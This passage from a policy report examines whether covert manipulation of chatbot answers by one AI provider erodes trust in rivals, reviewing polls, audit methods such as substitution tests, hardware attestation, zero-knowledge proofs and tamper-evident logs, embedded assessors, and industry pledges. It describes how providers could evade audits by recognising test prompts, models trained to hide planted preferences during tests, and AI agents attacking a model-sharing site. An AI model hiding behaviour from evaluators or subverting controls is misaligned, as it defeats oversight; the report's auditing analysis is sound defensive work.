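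The publicized cases may also overstate how readily distrust spreads to rival companies. Reporters are more likely to cover an incident that involves a famous owner or angers many people, and those may be the incidents most likely to affect rivals. If users shrugged off smaller discoveries, few people outside a forum thread would have heard of them.

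## What surveys show about trust in one provider and in the whole industry

Surveys show that Americans rate AI providers quite differently and that the ratings don't all rise and fall together. These surveys are a better guide to public opinion than commentators, who readily extended their suspicion of one chatbot to others. But most respondents have no opinion of Anthropic or xAI, and few published figures were collected close enough to an incident to show its effect.

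### How far apart the providers score

The polling company Morning Consult surveys Americans about AI brands every day. It asks whether they trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot," "some," "not much" or "not at all," or have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. In the table, the first two answers count as trust and the next two as distrust. Net trust is the share of respondents who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

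| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | −5.4 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | −1.5 |
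| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

Gemini's net trust is about 25 points higher than xAI's. Among people who gave an opinion, about 65 percent trusted Anthropic and 58 percent trusted OpenAI. Their net trust is almost equal, at 8 and 9 points respectively, only because so few people know Anthropic.

The gap is wider in the Axios Harris Poll, in which people rated only companies they were familiar with. The Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 Americans between February 13 and March 3, 2026, and asked about six aspects of each company's reputation. Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 most visible companies and OpenAI ranked 68th (Axios, 2026).

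Trust scores also depend on whether the pollster names the company or its product. Net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points in the United States, twice the figure for OpenAI. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that an average of 29 percent of people across six countries trusted ChatGPT and 18 percent trusted Gemini in June and July 2025. Gemini's lead over OpenAI in the later American figures therefore doesn't show that Gemini overtook ChatGPT.

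### AI companies as a class

People can distrust the industry and still trust some of the companies in it. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 American adults on May 6, 2026, the share who said AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points lower than the share who said they couldn't. Yet the month before, average net trust in ten leading AI brands was positive, at 8.5 points. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a low score for "AI companies" clearly isn't a measure of people's opinions of each provider.

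People also distinguish AI companies from other technology companies. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* describes a 2025 survey in which more than 30,000 people in 33 markets rated 21 types of company on how well each fulfills its responsibilities to society. Technology companies ranked in the top five in the United States and the United Kingdom, while AI companies ranked much lower. If distrust spreads after a scandal at one chatbot provider, it may therefore affect other AI companies more than technology companies in general.

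Opinions in later surveys are also mostly negative. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19. It found that 37 percent thought AI companies did more harm than good, while 27 percent thought the opposite. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

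Several widely quoted figures measure trust in groups other than AI providers. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33 percent of Americans had confidence in tech company leaders in November 2026, the lowest figure for any group the Pew Research Center asked about. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30.

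General worry about AI is a separate matter, and survey results on it depend heavily on wording. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys, including a Pew survey in which 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited. But in an early October poll reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which asked simply whether people viewed AI favorably, 46 percent said yes and 45 percent said no. A month earlier, unfavorable views had led by nine points.

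### Do the scores move together?

Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven of the ten brands Morning Consult followed lost net trust and three gained, including Apple Intelligence, which rose 1.2 points. Many of these changes could be due to chance. Morning Consult completes between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand. Even with 5,000 interviews in each month, a change in OpenAI's net trust would have to exceed about three points to be distinguishable from sampling error, by the standard sampling formula. With 700 interviews, only xAI's fall would be clearly larger than chance.

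Politics has changed several providers' scores without an exposé about any of them. From October 2025 to April 2026, Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 points to 7.4, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Meta, Nvidia and X. Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military and surveillance uses for the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point in 2026. That was the first year the poll included Anthropic (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

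National differences are just as hard to attribute to a provider's conduct, because people in each country were judging much the same product. Over the same year, ChatGPT's net trust rose 9.9 points in India and 4.6 in the United Kingdom, but fell 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia.

Some of the decline also began before the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* reproduces figures from the communications firm Edelman, apparently from 2024, showing that American trust in AI companies had fallen from 50 to 35 percent in five years. Trust has also fallen outside AI. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that Edelman measured a three-point fall in trust in technology companies going into 2026. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* describes falling trust in science, charities and the United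 Nations.

### Before and after the incidents

xAI is the clearest candidate for a provider hurt by its own conduct. Its score fell 5.5 points over the year in which Grok brought up South Africa unprompted and later made antisemitic remarks. But Perplexity's score fell almost as far without a comparable scandal, and opinions of Elon Musk could also have lowered xAI's score.

Rivals did not obviously lose trust. The changes over the year imply that the ten-brand average was about 10 points in April 2025. It rose to a peak of 12.1 in October, and both Grok incidents happened during that period. This is evidence against a large spillover, although whatever was raising trust could have hidden a smaller one.

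The average then fell by 3.6 points between October 2025 and April 2026. Laughlin links the fall to news about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. Distrust may also have spread from OpenAI, since the fall came shortly after users discovered that ChatGPT was covertly switching models, but OpenAI lost less over the year than Perplexity, Meta AI or xAI.

Anthropic's score was slightly higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, even though developers had spent weeks complaining about Claude Code. Either most of the public had not heard the complaints, or the company's dispute with the government had won it enough trust to offset them.

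The Morning Consult and Axios Harris figures predate the release of Claude Fable 5, so they provide only a baseline for judging how the hidden limits of June 2026 affected trust. Some later figures measure popularity, which can rise without trust. *Gen Z Now Treats Claude And OpenAI Like Consumer Brands* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that the shares of young Americans who would consider Claude and OpenAI both doubled in the second quarter, but the quarter ended only three weeks after the launch. In August, YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) ranked Claude fifth among recent users of generative AI, 6.1 percent of whom preferred it to other tools. Gemini's score had risen most, but Gemini was already gaining trust before June.

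### Most people may never have heard of the incident

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that, of 2,187 registered voters surveyed in March 2026, 74 percent had heard of OpenAI, 47 percent had heard of Anthropic and 15 percent had heard of xAI. In Verasight's June survey, 51 percent had heard of Grok, xAI's chatbot, so many people who knew about Grok's strange answers may not have connected them with xAI.

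Verasight conducted that survey just over a week after Anthropic apologized for its hidden limits. It asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe, apparently referring to the dispute that had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Far fewer people probably knew about one paragraph in a system card than about that dispute.

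Even a strong reaction among the people who knew would barely change national poll results. About 9 percent of adults had used Claude in the previous 30 days. If a fifth of them heard about the hidden limits, that would be roughly 2 percent of all adults. If a quarter of that group then went from trusting OpenAI to distrusting it, OpenAI's net trust would fall by only one point, well within the sampling error of Morning Consult's largest monthly samples. A provider that sells mainly to programmers could therefore lose many customers without a noticeable change in a national poll.

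### Questions about bias and hidden influence

Pollsters have asked about AI bias, but usually not about providers secretly changing answers. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. Only 32 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56 percent trusted it not much or not at all. Respondents were more evenly split on whether AI provides accurate information, at 47 to 45 percent. Some people apparently trust AI's accuracy but doubt its fairness.

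Respondents asked about "unbiased decisions" could be thinking of an algorithm that rejects job applicants because of their race, or of a political slant learned in training, rather than of deliberate steering by a provider. The question is also about AI in general, so the answers can't show whether people suspect some providers more than others.

Morning Consult's May survey came closer to asking about honesty. Only 13 percent of respondents agreed that American AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. About 31 percent agreed that the companies put profit ahead of the public good. But none of the 16 criticisms in the survey was about secretly altering answers.

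Many Americans also doubt AI companies' motives when the companies propose rules for their own industry. In the Verasight survey, 43 percent thought these proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the same survey, 89 percent supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. These answers are about safety, but they suggest the public would want more than the companies' word on other matters too.

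### Why a parallel decline doesn't prove spillover

Suppose a scandal breaks at company A, and over the next month net trust falls by eight points for A and three for its rival B. If B's score also fell three points among similar people who never heard about the scandal, there was no spillover. If it stayed level among them, the scandal lowered B's score by three points. If it fell five points among them, the scandal helped B by two points, even though B's score went down.

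People who hear about a scandal usually differ in other ways from people who don't. A developer who read about Anthropic's hidden limits probably also read about layoffs, outages and OpenAI's own problems. A researcher who compared her trust with that of someone who ignores technology news would attribute the effect of all those stories to Anthropic.

An industry average is also hard to interpret because it includes the offending provider. The fall in xAI's score alone lowered Morning Consult's ten-brand average by more than half a point, regardless of any change in trust in the other nine. A brand's net trust can also fall without anyone losing trust in it, if people who had never heard of it form a bad first impression.

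### A study that could separate the three views

In a panel survey, researchers could ask the same large group of people every month about six providers, using both company and product names. After the next exposure of covert manipulation, they would ask who had heard about it. They would then compare how opinions of each rival changed among people who had heard and among people who had not but whose earlier answers had followed the same trend. Some respondents will claim to have heard of anything, so researchers could estimate how many do this by also asking about an invented incident. Alvarez and colleagues similarly included a fictional company called Moros in their list, and 1.8 percent of respondents said they knew it.

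A randomized experiment would give firmer evidence of cause. Researchers could measure participants' trust in each provider a week beforehand, then randomly give them one of four articles:

- an unrelated story;
- an accurate account of Anthropic's hidden limits;
- an accurate account of the instruction that told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump; or
- the account of Anthropic's limits with the name replaced by "an AI company."

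Verasight's June survey varied a name in a similar way. Half the sample read about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and the other half read the same proposal from "a Senator." Support was 64 percent with the name and 69 percent without it. In the experiment, the unnamed version would test whether naming the offender keeps blame away from its rivals, and the Grok version would test whether people are less likely to blame rivals for something tied to one owner's politics.

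After reading, participants would rate every provider again and estimate how likely each was to alter answers secretly. Researchers should vary the order of the companies so that one rating doesn't influence the next. They could also offer participants a free month with a chatbot of their choice, to measure switching separately from trust. The three views predict different results compared with the group that read the unrelated story:

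| View | Trust in the offender | Trust in rivals | Choice of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Falls | Falls | Some people may still switch |
| Competitive gain | Falls | Holds or rises | More people choose rivals |
| Common cause | Changes little | Low beforehand and unchanged | Changes little |

Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation. The measurements taken a week earlier could roughly halve that number if people's answers are fairly stable. Researchers would also need to recruit extra programmers and other heavy users, because a national sample would contain too few to analyze separately.

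The experiment would show how people react once they know about an incident. Many people never hear about one in ordinary life, and the panel could measure how many do. If the article lowered trust in OpenAI by ten points among readers, but only 2 percent of the public heard about such incidents, average trust nationally would fall by about a fifth of a point. Among programmers, perhaps half of whom would hear, it would fall by five points.

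## How outsiders could check that answers are not covertly altered

Most Americans want the most powerful AI systems to be independently reviewed before they are released. Such a review could not show whether a provider covertly alters answers, because the provider can change what users receive at any time after release.

To show that it doesn't, a provider would have to prove four things:

- The model it names is the one answering.
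- The instructions it has published are the ones in use.
- No hidden rule changes the answers for some users or topics.
- Training gave the model no concealed aim.

A provider could tamper with the Seoul itinerary by having a cheaper model write it, adding an unpublished line about a booking site to the system prompt, adding that line only for users who seem wealthy, or training the model to recommend the site. A check that catches one of these methods may miss the others.

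### Comparing answers with those of a genuine copy

Most research on outside checks concerns which model produced an answer. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and they can save money by charging for a large model and answering with a smaller one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect this substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. When researchers added a system prompt telling Google's Gemma and two other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models generally said they were LLaMA. Questions about technical details such as size identified the model less than 5 percent of the time.

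Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely and is cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy.

Another method, model equality testing, compares many answers at once. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the provider and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then counts how often two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. The auditor then calculates

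average matches within the provider's answers + average matches within the genuine answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets.

To check whether two sets of answers came from the same model, the auditor adds the average number of tokens that answers share within each set, then subtracts twice the average number shared between sets. The result should be close to zero if one model wrote everything. If answers share 12 tokens on average within each set but only 9 between sets, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random and repeats the calculation, 1,000 times in this study. If the original result is larger than 95 percent of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

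On smaller models, the test usually detected quantization only about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but became less sensitive when the provider mixed in answers from the genuine model. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an audit that is harder to recognize because it sends each prompt only once. The auditor checks how each answer ranks among those a genuine copy of the model would give. The ranks should be spread evenly if the API is running the same model and bunch up if it is running a substitute.

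Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the named model under any ordinary settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time on 26 honest services. When a provider secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 setups tested. But it counts default system prompts among the ordinary settings, so a provider that changed only its instructions could go undetected.

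These comparisons need a genuine copy of the model. Anyone can get one for an open model such as Llama, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. *KBF* (2026), which compares many such auditing methods, notes that the rank-based test needs open weights for this reason.

Even when a model is closed, outsiders can compare its answers today with last month's. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with a standard statistical test and could detect even subtle additions to the prompt. It proposes community-run observatories that would collect answers and share the cost. An observatory might have detected within days that Anthropic had limited Claude Code's replies in April 2026, although it could not have identified whether the cause was an instruction, a bug or a new model. It would also miss any rule already in place when sampling began.

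### What a random sample would miss

Covertly altered answers may be much rarer than the substitutions in these experiments. API-TAIL could usually detect substitutions when they made up one answer in ten. The hidden limit on Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic, a rate more than 300 times lower.

If an auditor examines n requests chosen at random, the chance that at least one is affected is

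1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ.

This comes to about 26 percent for 1,000 requests and 95 percent for 10,000.

The auditor also has to recognize an altered answer when she sees it. If she recognizes only one in five altered answers, her chance of catching at least one in 10,000 requests falls to about 45 percent, and she needs about 50,000 requests to bring it back to 95 percent. If she also mistakes one normal answer in 100 for an altered one, she will get about 500 false alarms and three correct detections from those 50,000 requests.

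The formula assumes an outsider can sample real traffic, which only the provider has. She has to write her own requests and send them from her own account. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen organizations shared all their answers with her, the chance that any of them was in that group would be at most 63 percent.

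It helps enormously to know where to look. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 percent of their requests would have been altered, and ten requests from one of them would have about a 97 percent chance of including an altered answer. (AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower these figures.)

An auditor who suspects that a provider has a hidden rule for altering answers to certain users can send the same requests from two kinds of account, one that appears to belong to the targeted group and one that doesn't. This could expose a rule aimed at supporters of a political party, but not one aimed at a single journalist unless the journalist took part. Auditors also wouldn't run the test for a rule they didn't suspect.

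### Evidence from the hardware

Some processors, including Nvidia's widely used H100, can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that would change if even one character of the software changed. It then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. A user's app can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a version outsiders have inspected.

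Cai and colleagues describe attestation by secure hardware as needing less computation than cryptographic proofs but depending on special equipment and on providers' willingness to adopt it. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a post on a technology company's blog, says the method is available now but does not protect the H100 chip against sophisticated physical attacks. Users who distrust the provider can't dismiss such attacks, because the provider, or a cloud company it pays, has physical control of the chips.

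According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account from the research group FAR.AI, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Users could then learn whether they were getting the version that outside evaluators had tested.

But attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the system prompt is on an ordinary server in front of that area, the provider can add the line about the booking site there, and the attestation will still correctly show that the genuine model wrote the itinerary. To rule out hidden instructions and rules, the provider would have to run everything between the user's app and the answer inside protected hardware, and outsiders would have to inspect that software and every update to it.

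### Proving how a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. It can send each answer with a proof that those weights produced the answer. The user checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

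Until recently, these proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that another system, on a 13-billion-parameter model, would need 23 days to prepare the commitments and another 18 to prove a 2,000-token answer. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

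In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve, which the company built with outside cryptographers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Someone who checked 50 answers of that length a day would download nearly a gigabyte of proofs daily.

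Proving an answer takes the provider about 72 times as much computing as serving it, or 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests. If the provider proved only one answer in 1,000, its computing bill would rise by about 7 to 9 percent. Someone else would have to choose which answers to prove, and only after the provider had sent them, because otherwise the provider could behave well just for those answers.

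Users could also request a proof of any answer that looked suspicious. Auditors would then not have to sample an affected request by chance, because the affected user could start the check.

But if the proof covers only the model, the provider can add the booking-site line to the system prompt and still produce a valid proof that the named model wrote the itinerary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof certifies an answer when it ties together the model, the input and the computation. Here the input would have to include the published system prompt, word for word, and the proof would also have to cover any filter that edits the answer afterwards.

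The software could contain mistakes too. The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to show that the protocol is sound, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Outsiders can at least examine the code. By contrast, noze reports that a company called Attestable had announced a speed of 53 tokens per second on a smaller model but, as of August 12, had published nothing that would let anyone else repeat the test.

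Methods that require less computation provide less certainty or privacy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and the user checks a few of them at random. Making the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in the system zkLLM. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights, and a few checks can miss a small change.

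*TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, records small fingerprints of a model's internal activity as it writes. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. To check a fingerprint, an auditor has to repeat part of the computation with the same model, so a closed provider would have to share its weights with the auditor.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

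A tamper-evident log would let outsiders see whether a provider had changed its published instructions after the fact. Each time the provider deployed a new system prompt, classifier rule or model, it would add a hash of that item to a public list. Every entry would also include the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would visibly break all the later ones. Because everyone would see the same list, the provider couldn't show one set of instructions to auditors and commit to another for its users.

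A provider may need to keep some rules private, such as safeguards against biological weapons. If it published only a hash of such a rule, an auditor who later read the rule could check that its text had not changed.

A provider's log may be incomplete. xAI updated its public history of Grok's prompts by hand, and the history lacked a line that was in use. Automatic logging would prevent that kind of oversight, but a provider could still leave out a rule on purpose. To prevent that, the serving software could reject any instruction or rule that isn't in the log, and secure hardware could attest that the provider is running this software.

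Outsiders would also need to know how the whole system is supposed to behave. Forethought suggests either extending the published standards for a model's training to every deployment or writing a separate "system spec" covering the model and the software around it. An auditor who found a rule about booking sites could then tell whether the provider had broken a promise by adding it.

### Assessors inside the companies

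If a provider keeps some rules private, an independent reviewer has to read them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, although neither set up its program to look for covert shaping of answers.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would receive "employee-like access." According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

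Those redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. It had given a similar reason for the hidden limit on Fable 5, so it might also redact the details of such a limit.

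Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges. These are serious weaknesses, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

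In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' own statements and on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch it | Two reports, after any redactions of confidential information |
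| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A report on released models only, after any redactions |

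Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

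Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but in a case of covert shaping, the company could use it to delete the rule that shaped the answers. The assessor would therefore need a dated record of what it first found.

The remits announced for these assessors do not cover changes that a provider makes to the answers the public receives while a model is running. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on training and internal use. METR's published work at Anthropic is about catastrophic risks. METR has broad access and might come across a hidden rule, but nobody has announced that it will look for one.

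Transluce comes closest to providing an outside check for covertly altered answers, since it will review how OpenAI tests for manipulation. But those tests measure how a model behaves, and if an assessor questions a copy of the model directly, the request bypasses the classifiers and instructions that affect a customer's request. The model could therefore pass every test even if ChatGPT were adding a line about a booking site to customers' answers.

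To look for hidden rules, assessors would need to see the complete history of system prompts and classifier rules, including what the software does when a classifier flags a request. They would also need to send test requests to the same servers that ordinary customers use, from accounts the provider couldn't identify. Their agreement with the provider could still let it redact details, as long as assessors could always report whether they had found an undisclosed rule.

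### Reports by staff

If a company uses a hidden rule to alter answers, someone there wrote it, and colleagues may have reviewed or maintained it. These people can know about the rule without testing thousands of requests, and may also know why the company wanted it. Forethought therefore proposes that providers pledge not to use undisclosed rules that alter answers for some requests, so that an employee who found one could reasonably report it.

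Embedded assessors can't fully serve as a confidential channel for such reports. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

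Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees might well discuss a hidden rule there first.

Employees have reason to be cautious about reporting a hidden rule. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by the company's AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They later voiced concern that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Whatever the reasons for the firings, someone who discovers a hidden rule may worry about being fired too. Employees would be safer if they could report to someone outside the company, with a guarantee that they wouldn't be fired or sued for it.

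Even well-protected employees can report only what they know. According to xAI, its own code reviewers missed the February 2025 instruction to Grok. Employees can also misunderstand a rule or hold a grudge, so whoever receives a report should check it against the log and the serving software.

### A concealed aim is the hardest to rule out

An assessor with enough access could find a hidden rule, because it exists as a line of text, a piece of software or a set of extra weights. An aim that a provider has trained into the model is harder to find because it may be spread across billions of weights. An outsider could confirm the model's identity and read every instruction, yet still not know how the model would answer a question nobody had tried.

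Parts of the training process are becoming easier to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for zero-knowledge proofs of training, took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the calculations it covered for a 512-token sample on four models with one to two billion parameters. The largest model, with 13 billion, took about 131 seconds. Proofs like this could eventually show that a provider followed the training procedure it described. But the proof would still be valid if the training data included thousands of travel guides praising one booking site. Somebody would have to find the guides and work out whether the provider had included them on purpose.

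Testing the finished model also doesn't settle whether its answers are covertly altered. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether more capable models would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Tests for a different danger, a planted commercial or political preference, have the same problem, because the provider could train the model to hide the preference whenever a question looked like a test, or to show it only to certain users.

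Apollo and Goodfire are working on related problems at OpenAI, including whether training has encouraged models to subvert their developers' controls. They are mainly looking for aims that OpenAI didn't want. If OpenAI trained a model to secretly favor a booking site, the model would be doing what its developer intended, so a search for unwanted aims could easily miss the bias.

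## Whether competing companies would make and keep a joint commitment

The strongest checks on covert shaping need the provider's cooperation. Cooperating costs the provider money and limits what it can do later, so it will want to know what it gets in return and whether its rivals will accept the same limits.

### What each company stands to gain

Suppose six providers could each earn an extra $10 million a year by covertly promoting products. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that reporters expose a provider that does this, which costs it $30 million in lost business. (These figures are made up, like those in the earlier examples.)

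If distrust spreads, the exposure also costs each of the five rivals $5 million. A provider that shapes its answers can then expect to gain

10 − 0.20 × 30 = $4 million

from its own conduct, whatever the others do, while costing each rival an average of $1 million. If all six do it, each gains $4 million and loses $5 million because of the other five. They would all be better off if nobody did it, so they have a reason to make a pact. But each would do better still by secretly breaking the pact while the others kept it.

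A provider could also refuse to sign and let the others pay to restore the industry's reputation. Nash, who studied environmental codes written by trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. In the example, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above one in three, or if the pact adds a penalty of more than $20 million for members that get caught.

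Under competitive gain, customers leave the exposed provider for its rivals, which might earn each rival $5 million. Company B then has no reason to help keep company A honest. If B is honest, it would rather prove its own conduct and leave A to explain why it can't do the same. Once one provider has offered proof, silence from the others starts to look suspicious, so they may offer proof too, even without an agreement. They would still benefit from sharing a test because users could compare the results. But if B can't prove its conduct, it gets no credit for being honest, and covert shaping still earns it $4 million.

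If people already distrust the whole industry, exposing one company's covert manipulation costs its rivals nothing and probably costs the company itself less than $30 million. A pledge about hidden changes would also do little for trust, because it wouldn't address concerns about layoffs, deepfakes or privacy. It might look self-serving to the many Americans who think AI companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit.

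### What a passed check adds to a pledge

In the earlier example of two providers, an exposé of company A raised a user's suspicion of company B from 25 to 46 percent. Suppose B then takes a check that every honest provider passes and that 20 percent of manipulators also pass. If B passes, her suspicion falls to

(0.46 × 0.20) / (0.46 × 0.20 + 0.54 × 1.00) = 0.146, or about 15 percent.

She now trusts B more than she did before the scandal. Under the same formula, the effect of signing depends on how much more likely an honest provider is to sign than a dishonest one, so a signature alone may achieve nothing.

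| What B does | Manipulators that would do it | Honest providers that would do it | Suspicion of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Signs a pledge that anyone can sign | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Signs a pledge that scares off some manipulators | 60% | 100% | 34% |
| Signs a pledge that manipulators use as cover | 90% | 70% | 52% |

When B passes its check, company C also benefits, even though C was not checked. The user infers that the industry's norms are better than she feared, so her suspicion of C falls from 46 to 40 percent. Her suspicion of B falls by 31 points. Free riding is therefore less of a problem with checks than with a general effort to improve the industry's reputation, because most of the benefit of a check goes to the company that pays for it.

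Providers still have a reason to act together. If three more pass the check, the user's suspicion of each of the four that passed drops to about 7 percent, half the level B could reach alone. This assumes that the checks fail independently. If every manipulator hides its rules in a way the auditors' method can't detect, four passes give her little more evidence than one.

### The chemical industry's pledge

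The American chemical industry tried a pledge without outside checks. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt.

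The program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association didn't require anyone outside the company to verify the assessment, and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for falling short.

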